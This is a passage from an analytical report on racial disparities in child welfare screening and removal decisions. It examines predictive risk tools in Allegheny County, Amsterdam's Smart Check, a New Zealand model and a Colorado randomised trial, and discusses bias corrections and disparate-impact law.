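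Poverty is also an unreliable benchmark. Hispanic children were more than twice as likely as white children to be poor, yet callers reported the two groups at about the same rate. Drake and colleagues point out that most harm measures were also about equal for the two groups, which suggests that measures of harm are better benchmarks than poverty. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of every child born in California in 2002, found that before any adjustment for family background, Latino children had more contact with the system than white children if their mothers were born in the US, and less if their mothers were born abroad.

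Drake and colleagues excluded Pennsylvania from their analysis of national data, and New York from the foster care part, because of problems with the records. Their results therefore don't directly cover Allegheny County or removals in New York City.

Alan Dettlaff, a social work researcher, is among those who put more weight on bias. In 2011, he and his colleagues found no racial gap in substantiation in one state after adjusting for income and other characteristics, but a gap appeared when they also adjusted for caseworkers' own ratings of risk. Drake and colleagues consider this weak evidence of bias. A defender could reply that, among families rated equally risky, caseworkers were more likely to confirm reports about Black families. The American Bar Association's *Bringing Data to Life* similarly states that the disparities are related to how caseworkers assess risk and are not due to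 poverty alone. Which reading of the 2011 study is right depends on whether the ratings were accurate, and the ratings alone can't show that.

Another objection is that poverty matters but does not excuse the system. Overhage, Beyer and Iruka (2026) point to state laws that count being unable to afford what a child needs as neglect. *Family Policing and Race*, by NCCPR, which campaigns against unnecessary removals, argues that explaining the gap by poverty would be an odd defence for agencies that deny confusing poverty with neglect. This objection is strong for neglect cases, which are the majority, but it does less to explain the gap in child deaths. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite recent evidence that poverty causes some maltreatment, although a law can still punish hardship where hardship puts children in danger.

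### Comparing children with the same risk

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could compare Black and white children who would have fared the same at home. Baron and colleagues estimated such a comparison for Michigan. They define an unwarranted disparity as a racial difference in decisions about children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. They measure that potential by whether the agency would investigate the family again within six months.

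Once a child enters foster care, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. The researchers addressed this problem by using the way Michigan assigns cases. The state hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most investigations in rotation, so within a shift or an area, chance determines who handles a case.

Some screeners' calls almost never end in foster care. Because nearly all of those children stay at home, their rate of new investigations is close to what the rate would be for all children of the same race if they all stayed at home. The researchers plotted each screener's rate of new investigations against their placement rate and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. This gave an estimated rate of new investigations of 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for white children.

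Subtraction then gives the number of higher-risk children who were screened in. Suppose that 141 of 1,000 white children would face a new investigation if left at home, and that 60 of them were screened out. The other 81 must have been screened in, so screeners sent 57% of the higher-risk white children to investigators. Repeating the calculation for Black children, and for lower-risk children of both races, gives the racial disparity at each level of risk. The same method works for the investigators' decisions.

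In a study of 206,570 calls and 244,576 investigations, screeners were 5 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than a white child with the same potential for maltreatment. Investigators were then 1.7 points more likely to place the Black child in foster care. Over the whole process from call to placement, the gap in foster care placement was 1.1 points, or 55% of the average placement rate of 2%. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of this gap and investigators for the rest. Adjusting for risk increased the gap, which was 0.9 points in the raw data.

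Most of the disparity in placement involved children at higher risk.

| Investigated children placed in foster care | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| **Would face a new investigation if left at home** | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| **Would not** | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The gap in the second row is not statistically significant. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that Michigan may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes, as well as removing too many Black children. They cite earlier research in the state that found foster care improved later outcomes for children whose placement depended on which investigator they were assigned. They also found that investigators were less likely to remove higher-risk children of their own race, and most of Michigan's investigators are white.

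Among children who would not have faced a new investigation, screeners were still 5.2 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child. This result is less prominent but matters more for a screening tool. Few of these screened-in children went into foster care, but their families went through an investigation.

The estimates rest on two main assumptions. The first is that cases are assigned to staff effectively at random. The researchers excluded sexual abuse cases and recent repeat reports, which offices assign differently, and found that the remaining cases looked similar across staff. The second is that screeners and investigators affect later maltreatment only through the decision to place a child. Investigators can also refer families to services, which might affect later maltreatment too. If one family in ten accepted services, the investigators' disparity would lie between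 0.8 and 1.7 points, however effective the services were. The range would include zero only if at least about 60% of families accepted, whereas take-up of one common programme was 5% to 10%.

The measure of risk is more open to doubt, because a new investigation is not the same as maltreatment. If callers over-report Black families, Black children's measured risk is too high, and Baron and colleagues note that their estimate would then understate the disparity. Over-reporting would also weaken their suggestion about white children, because some of the Black children in the higher-risk row might have been safe at home but likely to be reported again. Removing those children more often would have been a mistake and would not have protected them.

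Baron and colleagues' results in Michigan are hard to reconcile with the lower odds of placement that Drake and colleagues found nationally. Michigan may be unusual, but when Baron and colleagues used more limited data from almost every state, they found disparities among higher-risk children that were typically at least as large as Michigan's. The two teams also used different adjustments. Drake and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation and local income, while Baron and colleagues adjusted for what would happen to the child at home.

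People who attribute the gap to greater need can still point out that Baron and colleagues study only what happens after someone calls to report a child, and so don't test whether need explains why callers report more Black children. In places such as Allegheny County, most of the gap arises from those reports. Those who stress bias can answer that agency staff in Michigan treated children differently even when their measured risk was the same, and that an agency can change this without waiting for poverty to fall.

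Records of race are another source of error. The Michigan team's follow-up, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), compared the race that investigators recorded with the race that families had reported to the child's school. About 11% of the children whose families described them as Black had a different race in the agency's files, usually "multiracial" or "other". The team estimated that these mismatches hid 24% of the investigators' disparity among higher-risk children. That share is imprecise because the total disparity is 8.3 points, plus or minus about 7. Still, an agency should state how it classifies multiracial children before it publishes an index.

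### What over-representation shows about a tool

An over-representation index for the whole system can't show whether a tool contributes to the disparity. In the worked example, the index is 2.5 even though the tool selects the same share of referred children from both groups. It is more useful to compare the shares selected at the tool's own stage. The ACLU team estimated that Allegheny's high-risk label applied to 33% of Black households and 20% of others, a ratio of 1.65. If staff followed the labels, that step would widen the gap already present in referrals.

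The size of a gap at one stage depends on what an evaluator holds constant. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures for the period before the tool, the 11-point gap in screening fell to 6 points between children with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated retrospectively. Between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, it was 8.8 to 10.5 points. The 6-point figure may be too low if records linked to race push up Black children's scores by more than their future maltreatment would justify. But it could also be the more accurate one, because a score from 1 to 20 captures finer differences in risk than a yes-or-no measure of future maltreatment.

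Forcing the index down to 1 at the screening stage could do harm. To make Black children 10% of its 2,400 investigations, the hypothetical county would have to investigate 240 of them instead of 600. If 40% of those investigations still involved children with the target outcome, the county would reach 96 of the 300 Black children with that outcome and miss 204, up from 60. An index of 1 doesn't establish fairness either, because an agency could investigate the right number of families in each group without choosing the families it should.

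These figures can locate the stage at which a gap grows and show whether it widens after an agency adopts a tool, provided the agency keeps the same comparison population. They also show which disparities from earlier stages a tool carries forward. In their follow-up, Baron and colleagues simulated recommendations that would remove the unwarranted disparity in investigators' decisions by lowering the risk threshold for placing white children by about 4%. A disparity remained across the whole system because screeners had already sent Black children to investigators more readily. Removing that disparity too required lowering the threshold by a further 2%.

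### Disparate-impact law

These tests resemble the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy can be unlawful because of its effect on a racial group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including child welfare agencies. Baron and colleagues cite federal guidance from 2016 that required both screening and investigation to meet a disparate-impact standard.

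That standard came from regulations that federal departments wrote under Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can't sue to enforce them, so families had to rely on federal officials. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and directed the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations that December.

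The Justice Department's repeal did not amend the separate Title VI regulation of the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds child welfare agencies, so an agency needs to check the current text of that regulation. But a racial gap alone in a tool's selections is unlikely to bring federal action while the executive order is in force. Title VI still bans intentional discrimination, and some state laws prohibit more. Illinois, for instance, lets people sue state and local governments over practices with a racially discriminatory effect.

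Where such a claim is possible, showing over-representation is usually not enough, because the family must also tie the gap to a particular practice. If a family in the hypothetical county challenged the tool, the agency would reply that the tool selects 40% of referred children in both groups. The family might do better to challenge how the agency takes reports. The NYCLU, for example, wants New York to stop accepting anonymous calls, which it says would reduce malicious reports.

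## Correcting a biased model and testing it again on live cases

An agency that finds a gap it can't justify may try to correct the model before giving it up, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

### Three places to make a correction

Developers can change the data the model learns from, the procedure that fits it, or the threshold they apply to its scores. *Aequitas Flow* (2024), which describes a toolkit for comparing such methods, calls them pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

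| | What developers change | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | How much each past case counts | Some information in the records, and wider gaps for groups nobody is checking |
| **Training procedure** | The goal of the fitting, which now includes small gaps between groups as well as accurate predictions | Some accuracy, and often calibration |
| **Threshold** | The score at which members of each group get a flag | Equal treatment of people with equal scores |

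Separate thresholds for each group are the simplest correction to apply because they don't require changing the model. If Allegheny County raised its high-risk threshold from 18 to 19 for Black families only, fewer Black families would face a needless investigation. But white households scoring 18 would still be labeled high-risk when Black households with the same score were not, and the county would probably miss more Black children in danger. Raising or lowering the threshold for everyone avoids this unequal treatment but may not close the gap between the groups.

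Separate thresholds also carry the most legal risk, since staff must know each person's group and act on it. In the United States, they could prompt a claim of intentional discrimination. Weerts describes an exception in Dutch law that allows measures favouring women or members of an ethnic or cultural minority to reduce real disadvantages, if the difference in treatment is proportionate to that aim. The exception refers to race and sex, so an office that set thresholds by nationality might struggle to rely on it.

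Changing the training data is easier to defend. Developers need to know the nationality of past applicants, but the finished model can give new applicants with the same facts the same score, whatever their nationality. Some legal risk remains because nationality still shaped the model.

### Reweighting Amsterdam's data

Amsterdam left nationality and postcodes out of Smart Check, but the first version still wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that leaving out sensitive inputs often fails to prevent bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for them.

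The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which builds a score from separate contributions that staff can inspect. The city had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using caseworkers' loosely defined "investigation worthy" labels.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap by nationality, the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

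The city then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. In the hypothetical example below, 500 applicants have a non-Western nationality and 500 have a Western one. Caseworkers labelled 300 of the non-Western group and 250 of the Western group as worth investigating, or 55% of all applicants. If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 275 applicants labelled this way. Each case's weight is the expected number in its row divided by the actual number.

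| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Western, worth investigating** | 300 | 275 | 0.92 |
| **Non-Western, not worth investigating** | 200 | 225 | 1.13 |
| **Western, worth investigating** | 250 | 275 | 1.10 |
| **Western, not worth investigating** | 250 | 225 | 0.90 |

Amsterdam's weights ran in the same directions. To see how they change a model, suppose 400 of the non-Western applicants and 100 of the Western ones have several registered addresses, but having them is unrelated to the label within each group. In the original data, 58% of people with several addresses were worth investigating, compared with 52% of everyone else. A model using only this fact would score them 0.58 and 0.52. At Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, it would flag everyone with several addresses, which is 80% of non-Western applicants and 20% of Western ones.

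After reweighting, the figure is 55% with or without several addresses, so having several addresses no longer affects the score. An input that distinguishes good applications from bad within each group would still be useful.

The weights would correct the model if caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Western applicants, but if the difference between the groups was real, the model would now underestimate the risk in one group and overestimate it in the other. An agency can't determine which is true from reweighting.

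On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The city had reason to accept this because it had judged that measure less important.

The city had less reason to accept the effect on full-time parents. Parents whose applications gave no reason for investigation were already more likely to be flagged than people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. A city spokesperson later said the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

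A correction for nationality does not mathematically have to hurt parents, although Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off between groups unavoidable. The city could have checked for the effect and tried to limit it, but it would soon have run short of data. Dividing 3,400 cases by nationality, sex, parenthood and label gives 16 cells averaging about 210 cases each.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background. Suppose it wrongly flags 20% of migrant women and 20% of Dutch men, but 10% of migrant men and 10% of Dutch women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15% for migrants, Dutch people, women and men, so checking nationality and sex separately would reveal no gap.

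### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the live pilot to June–August 2023, while the City of Amsterdam says it began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. According to the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision.

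In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher proportion that found a problem, but investigations mostly increased. Flags were hardly more likely to be right than under the old process, although internal tests before the pilot had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

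In the city's more favourable account, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. If an office investigates more people and is right about as often, it must carry out more needless investigations. The city's project page gives no figures to support its version, so the journalists' account seems stronger.

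Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the council later agreed to end development. The project team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city went back to letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Why the gaps changed

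A badly set threshold probably explains much of the rise in investigations. If half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of live ones were, a live case scoring 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The calculation multiplies the odds implied by the score (0.56 ÷ 0.44) by the odds in the live population (0.07 ÷ 0.93). For a case at the threshold to have a 56% chance, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. The 7% counts only the live applications that caseworkers flagged, so the true share may have been higher, but the score would still overstate the chance.

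Lighthouse Reports also suspects the threshold was too low, because false positives had become much more common relative to false negatives. The reason Dutch applicants now fared worse is less clear. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags in every group, but the published totals cover only one threshold, so nobody can calculate from them how the gap would have changed.

The applicants may also have changed. Suppose a model flags 30% of the people in each group who have nothing to investigate. If half of each group is worth investigating, wrongly flagged people make up 15% of each group. If the proportion worth investigating then falls to 30% among Dutch applicants, their false positive share rises to 21%, even though the model still flags 30% of those with nothing to investigate. An analyst can check for such a shift by using the published totals to compare base rates and false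 positive rates across the two periods, but can't tell from them whether the people within each group had different assets or housing.

Chance could account for some of the differences. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the true gap could be zero. The city would have needed about 2,000 women and 2,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, and another 12 months at the pilot's pace would have been enough to reach those numbers.

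The results by nationality also changed less than the apparent reversal suggests. The first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the city piloted the reweighted model, whose results for the two groups were nearly equal on the earlier applications. Chance would therefore have to account only for a change from almost no gap to a gap against Dutch applicants.

Unstable labels are the hardest explanation to test. Experts judged the earlier applications in an exercise with no consequences, while enforcement staff judged the pilot's flags as part of their work. If those staff dismissed flags on Dutch applicants more readily, the model would appear biased against Dutch people even if it had not changed. The totals record only one judgement per application, so to check this the city would need two assessors to judge the same files independently, without seeing the model's result.

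Reweighting may have overcorrected. The journalists obtained totals for the model before and after reweighting, and for the training, pre-pilot and pilot data. Comparing both versions on the pilot applications would help to settle whether reweighting was the problem. If the original model also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, the cause would lie in the applicants, the labels or chance. If only the reweighted version did, the correction would be the more likely cause.

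These totals have limits. The journalists had to trust that the city's results were real, though they saw no sign that it had altered them. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were similar. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, which leaves de Zwart's question about migrant women unanswered.

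### Adding fairness to the training procedure

In the doctoral thesis *Potential Unfairness Associated with the Development of Predictive Risk Models*, Barmomanesh (2025) tried a different correction on New Zealand child welfare records. The data covered 54,111 children, all aged 14 or under, whom callers reported between April 2017 and March 2018. Barmomanesh linked their child protection records to data on benefits, criminal sentences, mental health and the census, and trained the models on 70% of the children.

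The target outcome was any of three events within four years: a finding of maltreatment, a social worker's decision to seek a formal family meeting or agreement, or a new report that the agency screened in. All three depend partly on the agency's own decisions.

Ordinary logistic regression finds the input weights that best fit the recorded outcomes. Barmomanesh added constraints that pushed the model towards flagging similar shares of Māori and other children, with similar false positive and true positive rates. Barmomanesh aimed to meet the "80% rule", which requires the lower of two groups' rates to be at least 80% of the higher one.

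The table compares the models on the 16,233 children held out for testing. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | Māori, ordinary model | Māori, constrained | Others, ordinary model | Others, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share flagged** | 77.1% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 58.6% |
| **False positive rate** | 62.0% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 43.0% |
| **False negative rate** | 14.3% | 21.0% | 36.1% | 26.3% |
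| **Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 children** | 225 | 187 | 156 | 210 |
| **Missed, per 1,000 children** | 91 | 134 | 184 | 134 |

All three comparisons now met the 80% rule. Overall accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 66.8%, or about 84 more mistakes among the 16,233 children. But the correction mostly moved mistakes between groups. Fewer Māori families and more non-Māori families would be investigated needlessly, and the model would miss more Māori children who had the outcome. Calibration between the groups also got worse.

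The model ranked children within each group about as well as before. Since Barmomanesh had included ethnicity as an input, this suggests the constraints worked much like separate thresholds, shifting one group's scores relative to the other's. Two children with otherwise identical records could get different scores because one was Māori, which brings back the legal problem.

As in Amsterdam, the correction disadvantaged a group it did not target. Barmomanesh counted Pacific children with the non-Māori group when training the model, then checked the results for 1,806 of them separately. Their false positive rate rose from 44% to 56%, higher than the corrected rate for Māori children. Barmomanesh concludes that the constraints did not appear to harm Pacific children, because the model identified 77% of those with the outcome, up from 67%, and the agency's existing decisions had a false positive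 rate of 58%. That is a reasonable argument for the model over current practice, but the corrected model still flagged more Pacific families needlessly than the ordinary model did.

Barmomanesh also tested the constrained model on 53,997 children reported the following year. The lower false positive rate was 80.4% of the higher one, so the model only just passed. The test used past records, and no agency had tried the model on live cases.

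The constrained model flagged 64% of children, far more than most agencies would want to investigate on a score alone. Barmomanesh suggests that an agency could flag only the top quarter, but the constraints were designed for a threshold of 0.5. An agency that did this would have to measure the gaps again at the new threshold, and might find that the correction no longer worked.

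## Comparing decisions made with and without the tool

A family's outcome depends on how staff use a model's score, which the model's error rates don't measure. Staff may follow, ignore or override a score, and how often they do each may differ by racial group. If they act on high scores for Black families but discount them for white families, a tool can widen the racial gap in investigations even when its error rates are equal for both groups. The gap can also narrow under a tool that labels more Black families high risk, if staff treated the two groups even less equally before they had it.

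The fair comparison is between the decisions staff make with the tool and the decisions they would have made without it. Nobody can observe both for the same family, so researchers have used an agency's earlier decisions for comparison, or have hidden from staff the scores of a randomly chosen group of families.

### Allegheny before and after August 2016

In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 neglect referrals from before and after screeners began to see scores. They counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as white if it listed a white child and no Black children. Screeners could often learn a child's race from the caller's description or the county's records.

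The researchers measured the racial gap in each period and subtracted one gap from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. A change that affects both groups equally, such as a shortage of investigators, cancels out. All figures below are in percentage points.

| Gap between Black and white referrals | Before the tool | Change | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screened in** | 10.9 | −3.3 | 7.6 |
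| **Screened in, with the same score and similar details** | 6.4 | −3.1 | 3.3 |
| **Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 only** | 9.2 | −6.0 | 3.2 |
| **A child removed within three months** | 3.5 | −1.7 | 1.8 |

A racial gap can shrink because staff investigate fewer Black families or more white ones. In the unadjusted figures, the screening rate fell by about 4 points for Black referrals and by less than 1 point for white ones. But screening rates rose at the top of the scale, where the high-risk protocol made investigation the default.

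The tool could affect removals only by changing which families investigators visited. To test this, the researchers added a control group of abuse referrals, which the county must investigate regardless of the score. The racial gap in removals fell by about 1.8 points among neglect referrals and by 0.1 points among abuse referrals. The difference, 1.7 points, is 48% of the original gap.

That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about 3.5 points to roughly no change, partly because the county had deleted its records of abuse referrals made before 2015. Using neglect referrals alone, with data back to 2010, the researchers got a more precise reduction of 1.9 points, but that comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of anything else that changed removals for one group more than the other.

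### Other explanations for the narrower gap

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the tool, screening rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel. Other events could have changed one group's rate more than the other's. Pennsylvania widened its legal definition of child abuse in a 2014 amendment and required more people to report it. The opioid crisis mostly affected white communities, so referrals about white children may have become more serious, which would narrow the gap even without the tool.

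Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation, who made the report, the children's ages and any mention of drugs or alcohol. With these adjustments, the reduction in the screening gap was only slightly smaller, at 2.8 points instead of 3.3. They also found that the gap had not been narrowing steadily in the years before 2016.

In the yearly figures, the overall screening gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, so the effect seems to have weakened over time, which the 3.3-point average does not show. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, the reduction lasted. This suggests that the default decision had more effect than the displayed score. It also makes a general trend a less likely explanation, because such a trend would have had to affect mainly the highest-scoring referrals.

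Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who built the tool, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consultancy. Their published estimates are smaller than some the county has publicised. An undated Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports that the tool cut the screening gap for the riskiest referrals by 83% and the gap in removals among investigated families by 73%. The 2026 paper reports reductions of 65% and 48%, but it measures removals among all neglect referrals.

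### Mistakes before and after

A narrower gap would be a poor result if screeners had achieved it by missing more children in danger, so the researchers counted mistakes in each period. They used later removals and substantiated allegations to judge which decisions had been wrong.

| Share of all neglect referrals | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
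| **Screened out, but a child removed within six months** | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| **Screened in, but no removal within six months** | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| **Screened in, but no allegation substantiated** | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The paper calls these false negative and false positive rates, but they are shares of all referrals, like the measure Amsterdam chose. The figures for abuse referrals show this, because the county investigates all of them. Their false positive rate in the usual sense would be 100%, but the paper reports 94% for white children before the county began using the tool.

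Every kind of mistake became less common for both white and Black children. The fall in missed cases is the weakest result, because a case counts as missed only if the child later enters care. If courts remove fewer children, screeners appear to miss fewer cases, even if their judgement hasn't improved. Among abuse referrals, the share followed by a removal within six months fell by about a quarter for white children and a fifth for Black children. Among neglect referrals, missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. But removals within three months did not fall among abuse referrals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a general decline in removals. Such a decline can't explain the drop in needless investigations, since fewer removals would make more investigations look needless.

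For referrals scoring 18 to 20, investigations that led to no removal became more common in both groups. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefit of catching more serious cases probably outweighs this drawback, and that these families may gain from services even when no child is removed. The records don't show how many families found the investigation helpful.

The tool also left much of the disparity in place. Among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, staff using the tool were still 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child, compared with about 9 to 10 points without it. A screening tool also cannot affect who gets reported. If half of referrals involve a Black child, the unadjusted changes in screening would lower the share of investigations involving a Black child only from about 56% to 55%.

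### What the tool would have done alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same tool. They compared four years of Allegheny's screening decisions with the decisions the tool would have produced without staff. The tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, compared with a 9-point gap in the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

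Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. The two findings are compatible, since one compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares staff using the tool with staff before it was introduced.

A hypothetical county shows how both can be true. Of every 1,000 Black referrals, 300 are high risk, 300 medium and 400 low. Of every 1,000 white referrals, 200 are high risk, 200 medium and 600 low. Before the tool, staff screen in 70%, 50% and 35% of the Black referrals at these three levels, and 50%, 40% and 35% of the white ones. With the tool, they screen in 80% of high-risk referrals in both groups, and their other rates stay the same. If the tool ran alone, it would screen in every high-risk and medium-risk referral.

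| | Black referrals screened in | White referrals screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff before the tool** | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| **Staff with the tool** | 53% | 45% | 8 points |
| **The tool alone** | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The tool narrows the gap by making staff more consistent about high-risk referrals, while staff keep the gap far below what the tool would produce by itself. In the example, the gap shrinks even though staff investigate more Black families than before, because investigations of white families rise even faster. An agency should therefore publish each group's investigation rate along with the gap.

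The comparison with the tool alone is relevant even though county policy never intended the tool to run alone. Allegheny's high-risk protocol already makes the tool's result the default, so the tool-alone figure indicates how decisions could change if supervisors stopped overriding it.

Staff turnover could cause such a drift. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. When referrals had similar scores and circumstances, senior workers also screened in far more of them than less experienced workers did. The researchers found no sign that these differences depended on the child's race. But if experienced staff leave and their replacements rely more on the score, an evaluation from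 the tool's early years may not describe the tool's later effects.

Allegheny's screeners do not always follow the tool's scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite earlier research by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova on a period when a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, presumably because they had other information about the family.

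### The Stanford evaluations

Allegheny County also commissioned two evaluations from Stanford researchers who had not built the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince looked for a break in trends after the county introduced the original version. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the results suggested that screening decisions became more accurate, particularly for referrals involving white children. The follow-up lasted only 17 months, which limited the evaluation's power to detect changes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial.

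The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children, mostly referred between January 2015 and July 2016, with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. This comparison was harder than the first evaluation's because more than three years separated the two periods, the county had changed other policies, and the later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

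Staff became about 2 percentage points more likely to screen in a neglect referral, mostly because they investigated more children under the high-risk protocol. The chance that an investigation led to an open case fell by 8 points, but it also fell for abuse referrals, so the tool probably wasn't the main cause. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points for neglect referrals and 1.5 points for abuse referrals. The 1.2-point difference is at most suggestive of what the tool and the related policies might have contributed.

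Racial gaps in screening decisions and case openings generally narrowed. Over the following 180 days, some gaps narrowed and others widened. The evaluators concluded that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared, and that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes or the pandemic.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives a more favorable account in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, its September 2023 summary of the second evaluation. The summary reports that 32% of the racial gap in investigations and 100% of the gap in removals were "eliminated", but neither figure has the asterisk that marks statistically significant results in its table. It also describes a "striking alignment" with two other studies, but one is an earlier version of the paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, and the other tested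 a different tool in Colorado.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Colorado study avoids the problem of comparing different years. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in one of the state's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. For a randomly chosen group of households, teams of about six workers could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. For the rest, the screen showed no score. A household stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

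The model used past records, but not the new allegation, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. A score never triggered a default decision. Workers didn't have to look at the score, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with hospital records. Among 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year, those in the group without scores averaged 0.21 injury-related hospital visits. Children whose scores were available averaged 0.06 fewer, or 29%. Hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which makes it less likely that injury visits were lower because families had become more reluctant to seek care.

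The confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so the true benefit could be modest. Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment, the rarest and most direct measure, showed no clear change. Grimon and Mills had not planned to limit the hospital analysis to the first year, but the result held when they included everyone.

It is also unclear how the tool achieved this. Workers investigated about 30% of referrals with or without scores, and having the scores did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score reduced the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving workers freer to concentrate on the new allegation. Some of their evidence fits this explanation. With scores available, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom workers screened out came to less harm.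 But the reduction in harm is only marginally significant, and the trial can't rule out that seeing any number would have made workers equally careful.

The results for Black children are promising but weak. Workers who could not see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child with a below-median score than other children at that level of risk, while workers who could see them screened in both groups at similar rates. Across all risk levels, the tool lowered the screen-in rate for Black children by 13 percentage points and roughly halved the racial gap, though the change in the overall gap was not statistically significant.

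Only 170 of the children were Black. When they were split by risk and by whether staff could see a score, the smallest group had 23 children, so a different decision about one child would change that group's rate by more than four percentage points. Siblings usually share a decision, which makes the effective sample smaller. A trial with 170 Black children has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the racial gap only if the change is about 20 percentage points or more. Grimon and Mills say they had too few low-scoring Black children to rule out an increase in harm among those whom staff no longer investigated.

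Like Cheng and colleagues, they calculated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the scores alone. Investigating the children with the top 30% of scores would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the tool. When staff could see the scores, gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller than they would have been using the scores alone, although some of these differences were imprecisely estimated. Both studies suggest that human judgement limits disparities that the scores would otherwise create.

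The trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and Vaithianathan's centre built the tool. The random assignment and outside hospital data still make the trial stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

### How caseworkers talk about scores

Wildeman and three colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas, another Colorado county. The transcripts cover 207 referrals in 41 meetings held soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The county randomly assigned some teams to see scores, which they were supposed to check only after an initial discussion. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral.

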